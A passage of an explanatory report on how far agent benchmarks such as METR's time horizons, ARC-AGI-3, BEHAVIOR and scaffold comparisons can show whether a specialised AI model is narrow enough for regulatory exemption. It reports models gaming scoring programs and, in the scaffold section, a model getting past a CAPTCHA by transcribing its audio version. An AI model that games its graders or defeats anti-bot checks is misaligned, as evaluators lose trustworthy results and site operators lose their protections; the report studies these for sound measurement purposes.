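Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that, to bracket a model's ability, METR needs some tasks the model can solve and some it cannot. The predictor fails every task, so the curve never crosses 50% within the data, and a shorter horizon will always fit better than a longer one.

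With *b* fixed at 0.6, a horizon of one second predicts a 50% chance of passing a task that takes a human one second, the shortest length in the suite. Cutting the horizon to a tenth of a second lowers the prediction to 12%, a hundredth of a second lowers it to 2%, and a thousandth lowers it to 0.25%. The model passed no tasks, so each cut improves the fit, and the estimate keeps falling towards zero.

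The slope is a second problem, because an analyst cannot use results with no passes to estimate how quickly success falls off. Suppose the analyst stops at the point where the model has a 1% chance of passing the one-second task. The horizon is then about 0.025 milliseconds if *b* is 0.3, 5 milliseconds if *b* is 0.6, and 70 milliseconds if *b* is 1.2. All three curves predict near-certain failure on every task in the suite, but the longest horizon is nearly 3,000 times the shortest.

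If someone published a horizon for the protein predictor, the figure would be either the length of the shortest task, reported as an upper limit ("under one second"), or a product of the assumptions in the fitting program. Many such programs use *regularisation*, a penalty on extreme values that stops a small or lopsided set of results from producing an absurd fit. When the model passes no tasks, the penalty alone determines where the fitted horizon stops falling, so a programmer who chose a heavier penalty would get a different horizon from the same failures.

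Such choices affect results even for the best models. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a regularisation mistake that had affected its published measurements. In a note that month, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, it reported that the correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Those models had plenty of both passes and failures to constrain the fitted curve. The change is small compared with the other uncertainties in a frontier model's horizon, but for a model with no passes, the regularisation penalty would determine the entire figure.

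A few lucky passes would not raise a model's horizon much. In the shell-script question, a program that picks one of the four files at random is right 25% of the time. People take about three seconds over that question, and a curve through that point with *b* at 0.6 gives a horizon of 0.8 seconds. Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at two seconds, so blind guessing scores close to a real language model at this end of the scale. The tasks under a minute also have only one step each, so a horizon of a few seconds reflects bits of programming knowledge and involves no chain of actions.

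The report on the protein predictor should say that it passed no tasks, how many it was given, and that the shortest takes a human one second. It should also describe how the tester presented the tasks, since a model hasn't really failed a question it never received in a form it could read. Even if a model fails all six attempts at a task, its true success rate could be well above zero.

A near-zero horizon can also mean either that a model can't pursue goals over many steps or that it lacks the skills being tested. A model trained on hospital administration, for example, might order supplies, rearrange shifts and chase late deliveries for weeks at a time. It would accept many kinds of goal and pursue them over many steps, so it would have much of what a regulator is looking for. But if it had never learned to program, it would fail METR's suite almost as completely as the protein predictor.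 A regulator who relied on the horizon alone would have no reason to treat the two models differently.

### A model that makes one very good prediction

A biology company might object that software tasks are unfair to its model and ask for a test in its own field, but that test would produce the opposite error.

Determining a protein's structure by experiment can take a long time, because a laboratory may have to make the protein, crystallise it, record how X-rays scatter from the crystal and work back to the positions of the atoms. Suppose the regulator assembles a suite of such problems that each take a skilled person 1,000 hours, or about six working months, and the predictor gets 90% of them right. With *b* at 0.6, the formula gives it a horizon of about 12,700 hours, which is more than six years of full-time work. If it got all of them right, the fit would put no upper limit on the horizon,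 for the same reason that the all-failures fit puts no lower limit on it.

The model makes one prediction per protein and takes no actions, yet this score would rank it as the most capable agent in the world. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI systems quickly do some tasks that take humans an extremely long time. The human hours are real, but they measure the difficulty of laboratory work that the model does not do.

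METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because a thousand people could share the problems out. The same rule stops anyone from counting 200 protein structures as one 200,000-hour task, but it leaves each structure at 1,000 hours. The work on a single structure is coherent and hard to split, because the laboratory must grow the crystal before it can record the X-rays.

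METR also generally gives the people it times the same instructions and tools as the agent. The predictor gets a sequence and no laboratory. A person with only a sequence, and no predictor of their own, would probably never find the structure, so there would be no successful attempts to average and no length to assign. Strictly applied, this practice would remove the task from the suite. But METR uses expert estimates where it lacks reliable timings, and an expert might well think of the laboratory and answer "six months", which could still give the task a length.

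Some tasks get past both rules. One example is to square a ten-digit number, keep the last ten digits, and repeat this 10,000 times. Each round needs the result of the previous one, so people cannot divide the work. At ten minutes per round, a person with a pencil would need about 1,670 hours, or ten working months. A program of a few lines finishes almost at once, so on this scale it has a horizon of at least ten months. Unlike the protein predictor, the program performs a long chain of dependent steps, but none of them requires a decision.

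METR's example of a typical long task does involve decisions: an engineer debugs a complex system, and each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A regulator could base a third rule on this, counting a task only if the right next action depends on information that the system can get only by acting. This rule would exclude the repeated squaring and also the protein task, since the sequence is all the model will ever see. It would include a theorem prover's tasks, because in practice the prover has to try a step to find out whether the checker will accept it.

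METR observes that agents often write code in one go where a human would iterate, so one system may need feedback on a job that a better system could do without it. If the regulator classified tasks by how a model does them, a model could become so good at a task that the task stopped counting under such a rule. It would be safer to build the need for feedback into the task itself, for instance by having a supplier reveal that an item is out of stock only when the system tries to order it.

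Driving is hard to classify under any of these rules. An eight-hour drive could count as one long task, because the hours have to come in order and people cannot do them in parallel. But eight drivers could take an hour each and pass on almost no information when they change places, because what happened on the road at noon hardly matters at four o'clock. One could equally describe the drive as a one-minute task repeated 480 times. METR did not need to settle this for software, but a regulator assessing self-driving vehicles would, because the answer changes the horizon by a factor of several hundred.

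### Horizons in different fields

Even a general model has no single horizon. In follow-up work in 2025, METR looked beyond its original task suite and found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude (three orders of magnitude is the difference between one minute and about 17 hours).

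Agents' success rates can differ widely even within one line of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents complete different research tasks at the company without help. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. All three are computing jobs at one company, and they would fall under much the same heading in METR's task suite.

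Everyday jobs can be even harder for agents. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, METR says that earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party.

Critics think the gap between the suite and ordinary work is large enough to undermine the whole measure. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that it is hard to say what of substance we learn from the benchmark. He builds on differences that METR had already listed: a program scores every task in the suite, no other agents are involved, few tasks limit the resources available, and few punish mistakes. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 such features and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, although performance improved over time at a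 similar rate on both.

The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from company data that AI systems reach 80% success on workplace tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts that extend METR's chart using a general index of AI capability are 41 and 33 times higher. The comparison is rough, because Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure himself and the forecasts are extrapolations, not METR measurements. Part of the gap also comes from timing different people, because a company's own researchers know their projects and work faster than METR's contractors. Naam allows for a tenfold difference from this, which would still leave a factor of three or four.

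These criticisms matter less for exemptions than for forecasts about jobs. If tidy tasks inflate language models' scores, the regulator will overestimate their agency, which is a safer mistake than exempting an agent by accident. The differences between fields are a bigger problem, because a model can have a long horizon in one field and none in another.

A regulator could handle this by testing a model in several unlike fields and reporting each result separately. Suppose a theorem prover has a horizon of ten hours in mathematics and passes no tasks in purchasing, programming, scheduling or correspondence. Its average horizon over the five fields is two hours, which is wrong for every one of them. The separate results would show strong ability in one field and no sign of ability in the others, which is the evidence a developer of a narrow model would want. They would also reveal the abilities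 of the hospital administrator, which might have a horizon of days in purchasing and scheduling and none in programming.

### Limits at the top of the scale

Most public argument about METR's suite concerns the best models, whose task horizons are too long for it to measure well. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used at that time.

The main cause is a shortage of long tasks. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model could solve some of the hardest problems in the suite, so few tasks remained that could set an upper bound. METR had anticipated this problem in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where it calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real agent's performance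 on each task. That horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that seemed faulty. METR considers even this biased upward, because it picks the luckiest agent for every task.

Cheating also makes task horizons harder to estimate. A model sometimes passes a task without doing the job, for example by exploiting a weakness in the scoring program, and METR re-scores clear cases as failures. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes on this basis, and 3 hours 50 minutes if the cheating runs counted as passes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, METR's June 2026 estimates varied so widely depending on how it treated cheating that METR did not consider them robust.

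In November 2026, METR published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes more open-ended and much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both accounts are second-hand, but they agree that the models did worse on work that called for judgement.

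In the update, METR asked general-purpose models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models failed at this kind of task but were still general-purpose. So if a domain model's failures all come from one kind of task, they don't by themselves show that it is narrow enough for an exemption.

### Limits that matter for a weak model

The 16-hour limit and the shortage of long tasks matter very little when testing a weak model. If a protein predictor fails every task that takes a person one second or more, adding a 200-hour task to the suite only adds six failures that any plausible curve already predicts. The limit and the shortage would matter if someone tested the model on problems from its own field that take people months.

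The lower part of the scale matters much more, but it also has weaknesses. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between tasks shorter and longer than a minute, which come from different collections. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that human time is a good guide to difficulty overall but reports a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A smooth curve is therefore least reliable at the task lengths where a modest agent would start to pass or fail. For a specialised model that passes some short tasks, the success rate at each length would be more informative than the fitted horizon.

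Faulty tasks also matter more for an exemption. When METR reviewed failures by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found that some were not the model's fault, because the instructions were ambiguous or the task required a tool the agent did not have. Removing seven such tasks raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. That change was well within METR's margin of error, but an applicant for an exemption benefits from every false failure, because it makes the model look less capable. A specialised model is also more likely than a general one to lack something the task's designers assumed it would have. The tester should therefore review the failures by hand, particularly if the model passes no tasks.

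Cheating needs different treatment too. METR discounts it because the model has not done the job, which makes sense for measuring how much useful work a model can do. But if a supposedly narrow model finds the scoring program, works out how it assigns marks and alters its answer to match, it has pursued a goal by a route that nobody laid out for it. That is some evidence of the open-ended agency the regulator wants to detect, so the run should count as a failure at the task but still go into the report.

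A model whose horizon falls near the regulator's limit is harder to classify. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so the result would not show whether the model met a four-hour limit. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which shifts all models' scores up or down together, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the figures in hours. A limit such as "no longer than GPT-4's horizon on the same tasks" would therefore be more stable than one of four minutes or four hours, as long as the regulator could still run GPT-4.

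METR has also tried a measure on which a model that achieves nothing scores zero, with no curve to extrapolate. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which an AI agent and human workers would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the money. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 on each one-per-cent gain in speed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, and the estimates for the six models ran from $0 to $3,300. But the contest is a single machine-learning project, so the hospital administrator and the protein predictor would both score zero.

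## What does an agent test show about a model that cannot read instructions?

A METR task starts with a written brief, and the agent carries it out by typing commands. Many domain models can neither read the brief nor type. A DNA model takes a string of the letters A, C, G and T and might return the most likely next letter. A weather model takes a grid of temperatures, winds and pressures and predicts their values six hours later. A driving model turns camera images into steering and braking.

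Suppose a tester asks the DNA model to find a bug in a script. The model has symbols for only four letters, so the instructions either cause an error or reach the model as nonsense. The tester records a zero, which would give the model the same "under one second" horizon as the protein predictor. But the zero shows only that the model had no way to read the task. It is not evidence that the model can't plan, because even an excellent planner with the same four-letter input would have scored zero.

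### Three causes of a zero

A model can score zero on an agent test for three reasons. It may not receive the task in a form it can use, it may be unable to express the actions the task requires, or it may receive the task and be able to take those actions but still not reach the goal. Only the third kind of failure is direct evidence about planning.

A model needs inputs for both the situation and the goal, and the goal is easy to overlook. A driving model can detect the road well but may have no input for a request to find the cheapest garage in town.

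| Cause | Example | How a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| No way in | A weather model gets an email about a late delivery | Give a person only what the model receives, and see whether they can do the task |
| No way out | A driving model has to fill in a form, but can only steer and brake | Write a script that already knows the solution, let it act only through the model's outputs, and see whether it succeeds |
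| No ability | A model sees the whole board and can press every key, but still loses | Set one-step tasks through the same connection, then longer ones |

If the person or the script cannot do the task, the tester should discard the result, because no model could have passed. If the model passes the one-step tasks but fails the five-step ones, the connection works, and the failures are evidence about the model's ability to string actions together.

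A model that fails even the one-step tasks is harder to judge, because the translation may have preserved all the information but put it in a form unlike anything in the model's training data. A tester could then train a probe on the model's activations, as researchers did with the chess and Sokoban networks. If the probe can predict the goal's location from the activations, the translation at least conveyed that information to the model. If it can't, the tester still doesn't know whether the translation or the model caused the failure.

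### A game with no stated goal

Testers can avoid part of this problem by choosing tasks that need no written instructions. The best-known example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests on puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Players get no explanation of the rules or how to win (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, although a game may allow only some of these. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions do not help. The player has to learn by trial how the game responds, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures. They rely on basic ideas, such as objects persisting and things falling.

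Each game has several levels, and the first is an easy introduction. The designers wanted random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though they accept lucky wins on first levels. Random play beats the first level of one public game once in 355 tries. The 110 private games are harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately unlike them.

The designers also needed a way to tell whether two games were really different, a problem similar to a regulator's in counting kinds of goal. They asked whether one program could solve both games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If each game takes 100 lines of code to solve, a program that solves both in 100 lines or fewer suggests that the games are too similar. A regulator could use the same rule, but the result depends on how well someone writes the programs, and 135 grid games would still count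 as 135 different things.

The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each completed level it is:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the AI system took and *h* is the human baseline. The score is capped for systems that beat the baseline. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. A system that completes only the first three levels, using twice as many actions as people need, scores (1 + 2 + 3) × 25% / 15, or 10%. If it had matched the human baseline on those levels, it would have scored 40%.

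ARC Prize got the human baseline by testing 486 members of the public. Ten people tried each game for the first time, without instructions, and the median attempt lasted about seven minutes. A game remained eligible only if at least two of them solved every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each one, and a typical person might fail many of them. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but changed this so that one unusually efficient run could not set the standard, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

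ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. A persistent system that would have won with six times the median gets no credit for that level or any later one, although a regulator considering an exemption might worry about it a good deal. But with no limit on actions, a program could win some levels by trying everything, without working out how the game works. A regulator could run the games with and without the limit and report the number of levels completed alongside the official score.

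A low score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that a system lacks agency. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.50% when the test came out, the best of any frontier model, although METR estimated that it could do software tasks of about 12 hours. The test requires a player to discover the goal of each game, whereas a dangerous agent could be told its goal.

ARC Prize also reports a result that helps to separate the three causes. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% with software from a team at Duke University. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the software. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that neither seeing the grid nor sending commands was holding the model back, since it could win through the same connection. That conclusion may be a little hasty, because the Duke software also let the model write code to extract information from earlier frames, which arguably gave it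 a better way to read the grid. The result also doesn't explain why the model failed the other game.

### What a game-playing or robot model would need to enter

The official test uses little language, but it gives every model a short written prompt stating that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with an action. To test a network that cannot process language, someone would have to replace that prompt with a direct connection to the grid and the keys.

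A network built for the grid can work without the prompt. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a 2025 preview contest won by a four-layer image network that learned by trial and error which actions would change the picture. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. This score is not comparable with Opus 4.6's 0.50%, because the games were different, but it shows that a system can score without any language. However, such a score may reflect extensive search rather than an understanding of the games, since the top two entries both explored as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination.

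The Sokoban network would need much more help. Its input consists of walls, boxes and targets, and it can only move in a few directions. A tester would have to translate 16 colours into those objects, add a way to click on any of 4,096 cells, and hope that the network's training in pushing boxes was useful. That training probably never required it to work out the goal, because the goal in Sokoban is always the same.

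The tester could train new input and output layers for the network, but that training might teach it to play. ARC Prize tries to keep systems prepared specially for these games off its main leaderboard for much the same reason. The tester could measure the effect by fitting the same new layers to an untrained copy of the network and training them in the same way. If both versions score 8%, the new layers account for the result, whereas a score of 30% for the original and 8% for the copy would mean that the original network contributed something.

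*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a household robot's model that takes in three camera images, the position of the robot's joints and a learned label for the task, and returns movements for 21 controls. A tester could show the model the game on a screen and let it press real keys in the simulator, but could not tell it to win, because none of its 100 labels means "win this game".

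### A hundred household tasks

That model was an entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, which is a better test for it because the robot already supplies the model's inputs and acts on its outputs. The 2026 contest sets 100 household tasks in a simulator, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, for a two-armed robot on a moving base. Entrants can train on 20,000 demonstrations, 200 for each task, by people operating the robot remotely.

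A robot's score on a task is the fraction of the task's conditions it meets, so a robot that puts away two of four plates might get 0.5. The Q-score is the average over all tasks. In 2025, when there were 50 tasks, the winner had a Q-score of 0.26 on hidden tests and fully completed 12.4% of its attempts, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

Larchenko and colleagues built on that winning entry in 2026 and scored 0.392 with a single model for all 100 tasks. Their final submission, which came ninth, used GPT-6 Astra for 14 of the tasks and scored 0.446, with 27.3% of attempts fully successful. They measured these figures themselves on the public versions of the tasks, because the organisers re-ran only the top entries on hidden versions.

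The tasks require thousands of actions but only minutes of human time. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), which describes the 2025 winner, gives an average of 6.6 minutes per task and 14 minutes for the longest. *Foresight* (2026) reports that the winner's successful runs on four of the tasks took an average of 8,557 simulator steps, which is less than five minutes at 30 steps a second. A robot that mastered these chores would therefore have a horizon of only a few minutes on METR's scale, despite acting alone for thousands of steps.

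The 2026 model has some of the flexibility one would expect from a general agent. Its training included no demonstrations of recovering from mistakes, yet when it dropped a beetroot, it picked the beetroot up and carried on. When it put a bin down too early, it dropped the can straight in and skipped the usual step of picking up the bin. Larchenko and colleagues think training on 100 tasks instead of 50 gave it more ways to recover.

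That flexibility seems limited to situations fairly close to the demonstrations. The Q-score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 in 2025 to zero in 2026. In seven of the ten test kitchens, the tray was on a lower shelf of the fridge, about 41 cm below where it had been in every demonstration. The lower shelf cannot fully explain the drop, because the model also scored zero in the other three kitchens. The team also saw the model skip a step and then get stuck, for example when it had to open a fridge with both hands full.

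The model cannot take on a chore outside its list. The organisers supply written descriptions of every task (BEHAVIOR Challenge updates, 2026), but this model never reads them. BEHAVIOR's goals come from a fixed set even for robots that do. *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) contrasts this with its own benchmark, which gives robots free-form requests.

Someone could add more labels, and the team's work gives some idea of how much work that takes. To go from 50 tasks to 100, the team started most new labels as a blend of the labels for similar old tasks, then trained the model for about 25 days, first on one chip and then on eight. Each new task also needed 200 demonstrations. A company that wants the robot to do one more chore might consider this a modest effort. Adding a task this way is still very different from giving an assistant a new goal in a sentence, and a regulator could reasonably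 call the robot's ability a set of skills in one domain.

Using the same robot, GPT-6 Astra had an average Q-score of 0.639 on the 14 tasks that the team gave it, compared with 0.108 for the household model. Astra practised each task in the simulator, studied the human demonstrations and kept notes, with no change to its weights. The comparison favours Astra, because the team picked tasks on which the household model was weak and Astra had mostly done better in trials. But it shows that a household score cannot distinguish a general agent from a robot that has learned a list of chores.

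Some of Astra's early problems also came from its interface. The team's software first estimated positions from camera pixels, and the robot missed objects by centimetres. When Astra sent short bursts of movement, it could not tell what had happened. The team fixed both problems by measuring depth and reporting the result of every movement, and they believe such changes mattered more than the wording of the prompts. A tester who saw only the early versions might have concluded that Astra could not plan a household chore.

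### A small puzzle solver that passed

A capable system can look incapable if it lacks the interface a test requires, but a test can also make a system look more capable than it is. In 2025, for example, a very small network did well on a test designed to measure general intelligence.

The test used the earlier ARC puzzles, which are static. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and a single rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can pass by memorising answers.

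*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network with 7 million parameters built to solve such puzzles. The network keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes six times, revises the draft, and repeats this cycle many times before giving its final answer. Training took about three days on four H100 chips. By the earlier figure of 10^22 FLOP for a week on 16 chips, that is around 10^21 FLOP at most, so the MIRI draft would let anyone train it without permission.

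The model solved 44.6% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% in the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize trained it again from the published code and got 40% and 6.2%. The comparison with language models was striking at the time:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
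| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

A regulator who used these puzzles to measure breadth would have ranked the Tiny Recursive Model above Gemini 2.5 Pro, which can write a letter or plan a holiday. The small model can only fill in grids, and it needs separate training for each family of puzzles. One of its designs solved 87.4% of very hard Sudokus but none of the mazes.

The model passed because most of the learning happened before it answered. Its training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the answers, and each puzzle had its own learned label, much like the household robot's tasks. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that under this procedure, the network receives only the new grid and the label when it answers, not the example pairs, so it must have learned anything it knows about the rule during training.

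Jolicoeur-Martineau also made 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle by swapping colours and by turning, flipping and shifting the grids. The model answered every copy, and its most common answer was used as the final one. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) finds that this voting raised the score considerably, that the model needed its labels, and that most of its performance came from the first cycle of revision. The model's success therefore depends less on long chains of reasoning than its design suggests.

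Overfitting to the public puzzles may also have helped, though probably not enough to explain the result. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that a similar earlier model had a claimed score of 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and scored 32% on puzzles its developers had not seen.

The puzzles measure breadth only if the solver has not prepared for them. A person who solves 40 unfamiliar puzzles has probably shown an ability that would be useful elsewhere. The Tiny Recursive Model's training run adapted it to each puzzle and produced a set of weights for those puzzles. This fits well with Kenton and colleagues' distinction between a training process that adapts and a finished model that does not. The puzzles also do not test agency, because the solver takes no actions.

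A regulator could guard against this by requiring the applicant to submit the finished weights before anyone reveals the tasks, and by allowing no training afterwards. The Tiny Recursive Model would then probably fail every new puzzle, because it would have no label for any of them. Like the DNA model's zero, this failure would occur because the model had no way to take in the task. But it would be better evidence of narrowness, because the developer's method can only supply the label by training on the puzzle itself.

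## How much does the scaffold change the score?

Even when a model can read a task and act on it, its score depends partly on the scaffold that runs it. Researchers have measured this effect by changing the scaffold while keeping the model and tasks the same. Some found no detectable difference, while others found a model's score doubled or tripled. A regulator needs to know which to expect, because a model that scores low in one scaffold might score high in another.

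### What a scaffold supplies

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, divide a scaffold's work into six jobs. The scaffold shows the model its surroundings, manages the text the model has to reread, runs the loop, carries out actions, stores files and progress, and checks the results. The scaffolds in the studies below do these jobs with different combinations of the following parts:

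| Part | What it does | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Let the model act, for example through a command line, a web browser or a file editor | The model can only describe what it would do |
| Memory | Keeps a record of earlier steps and shortens it when it gets too long | The model repeats work or loses track of the goal |
| Retries | Return a failed action to the model with the reason it failed | One mistyped command can end the run |
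| Planning step | Asks the model for a plan before it acts | The model acts on its first idea |
| Voting | Collects several possible actions and picks the best | The scaffold carries out every slip |
| Stopping rule | Ends the run when the model says it has finished, a check passes or the budget runs out | The run ends too early or never ends |

The simplest scaffolds have only tools, a history and a stopping rule, and leave the model to plan and check its own work.

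A scaffold's rule for ending a run can determine whether a model seems able to work unsupervised. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran GPT-6 Astra on the same web task in several scaffolds. In three of them, the model met a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to solve it. Two ended the run there, and the model scored zero. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sends a message to continue whenever a round ends without a sign that the task is complete. After two such messages, the model installed a speech recogniser, transcribed the audio version of the CAPTCHA, passed it and finished the task.

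### One task in ReAct and in Triframe

METR makes most of its task-horizon measurements with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", is one of the simplest scaffolds. The model takes an action, sees the result and then takes another action.

Suppose the task is to repair a script that should add up a company's invoices but prints a total that is too low. In ReAct, the run might go like this:

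1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a command to run the script. The scaffold runs it and adds the output, 9,400, to the history.
2. The scaffold sends the task and the history again. The model asks to see the invoices, and two of the amounts turn out to contain commas: "1,200" and "2,050".
3. The model asks to see the script, which skips any amount that contains a comma.
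4. The model edits the script so that it removes commas first.
5. The model runs the script again, and the total is now 12,650.
6. The model says it has finished, and the scaffold stops the loop.

The scaffold called the model six times, once for each action. It made no decisions about the invoices, so all the planning happened in the model's replies.

According to METR, Triframe adds three stages before every action. An *advisor* suggests a strategy, several *actors* each propose an action, and several *raters* compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out the action with the highest rating.

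At step 4, the advisor might suggest dealing with the commas. One actor proposes editing the script, another deleting the commas from the invoice file, and a third rerunning the script with more detailed output. Deleting the commas would correct this month's total, but the script would fail on next month's invoices. If the raters notice this, the scaffold edits the script and discards the other two proposals.

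With three actors and two raters, each action takes six calls to the model instead of one, so the six-step repair takes 36 calls. The same model is used for every role, with different instructions. Voting therefore helps only if the model is better at recognising a good action than at proposing one on the first try.

### Studies that found large differences

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three scaffolds on five models. Starace registered the predictions and analysis plan before collecting any data. GAIA is a benchmark for general assistants, with questions that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question.

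The three scaffolds were ReAct, planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor. In planner-actor-rater, the model breaks the task into parts, does them with tools and then reviews its own progress. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a complete plan without using any tools, then starts afresh and carries it out.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the harder questions with ReAct and 84% with planner-actor-rater, a gap of 28 percentage points. On the same questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 17 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 6 for GPT-5.5.

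The 28-point gap may be too large, because 348 of the 6,255 planned runs never finished. Most of these were lost to a software fault in handling replies from Anthropic's service, which mainly affected the two planning scaffolds. Starace left out the runs with this fault, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. Leaving them out seems fairer, since the model didn't cause the fault, but it could inflate the planning scaffolds' scores if the fault occurred more often on hard questions.

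The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so the gap may partly reflect better tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools and helped Opus about equally, multiplying its odds of success by 3.3 and 3.6 compared with ReAct. Either the tools or the loop could explain that result. But Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, solved only 22.6% of the easier questions with planner-then-executor, clearly worse than with planner-actor-rater. Because those two scaffolds had the same tools, the loop made a difference for Haiku at least.

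GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, the set of grid games with no stated rules, differ even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 62.7% with a standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's history. ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models from different companies. The higher figure is more relevant to an exemption because it shows what someone can get the model to do.

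Changing the scaffold can also reverse a ranking. Li and colleagues tested five models on 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 of them in a scaffold called OpenHands but only 19 in a leaner one called PI. GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in PI. The scaffold a regulator chose would therefore determine which of the two models it judged more capable.

*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models in four scaffolds on 67 office tasks involving ten languages. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 out of 1 in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, and 0.698 in OpenAI's Codex. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored between 0.781 and 0.790 in all four scaffolds. Each figure is the best of three runs, so the scores are a little high and the comparison is less certain.

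*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of runs, covering ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks. Nine of the models scored between 5.0 and 9.5 points higher in their best scaffold than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in a scaffold called OpenCode and 25.9 in one called Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

One reason is that Qwen kept calling tools that Goose did not have. In the 261 runs the researchers inspected, it made 69 such calls, nearly all to read a file. Goose is set up for models to read text files through the command line, and other models did so. In some runs Qwen eventually read the files but never produced finished work from them.

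### Studies that found small differences

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models, outperform METR's scaffolds. It compared Claude Code with ReAct using Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe using GPT-5.

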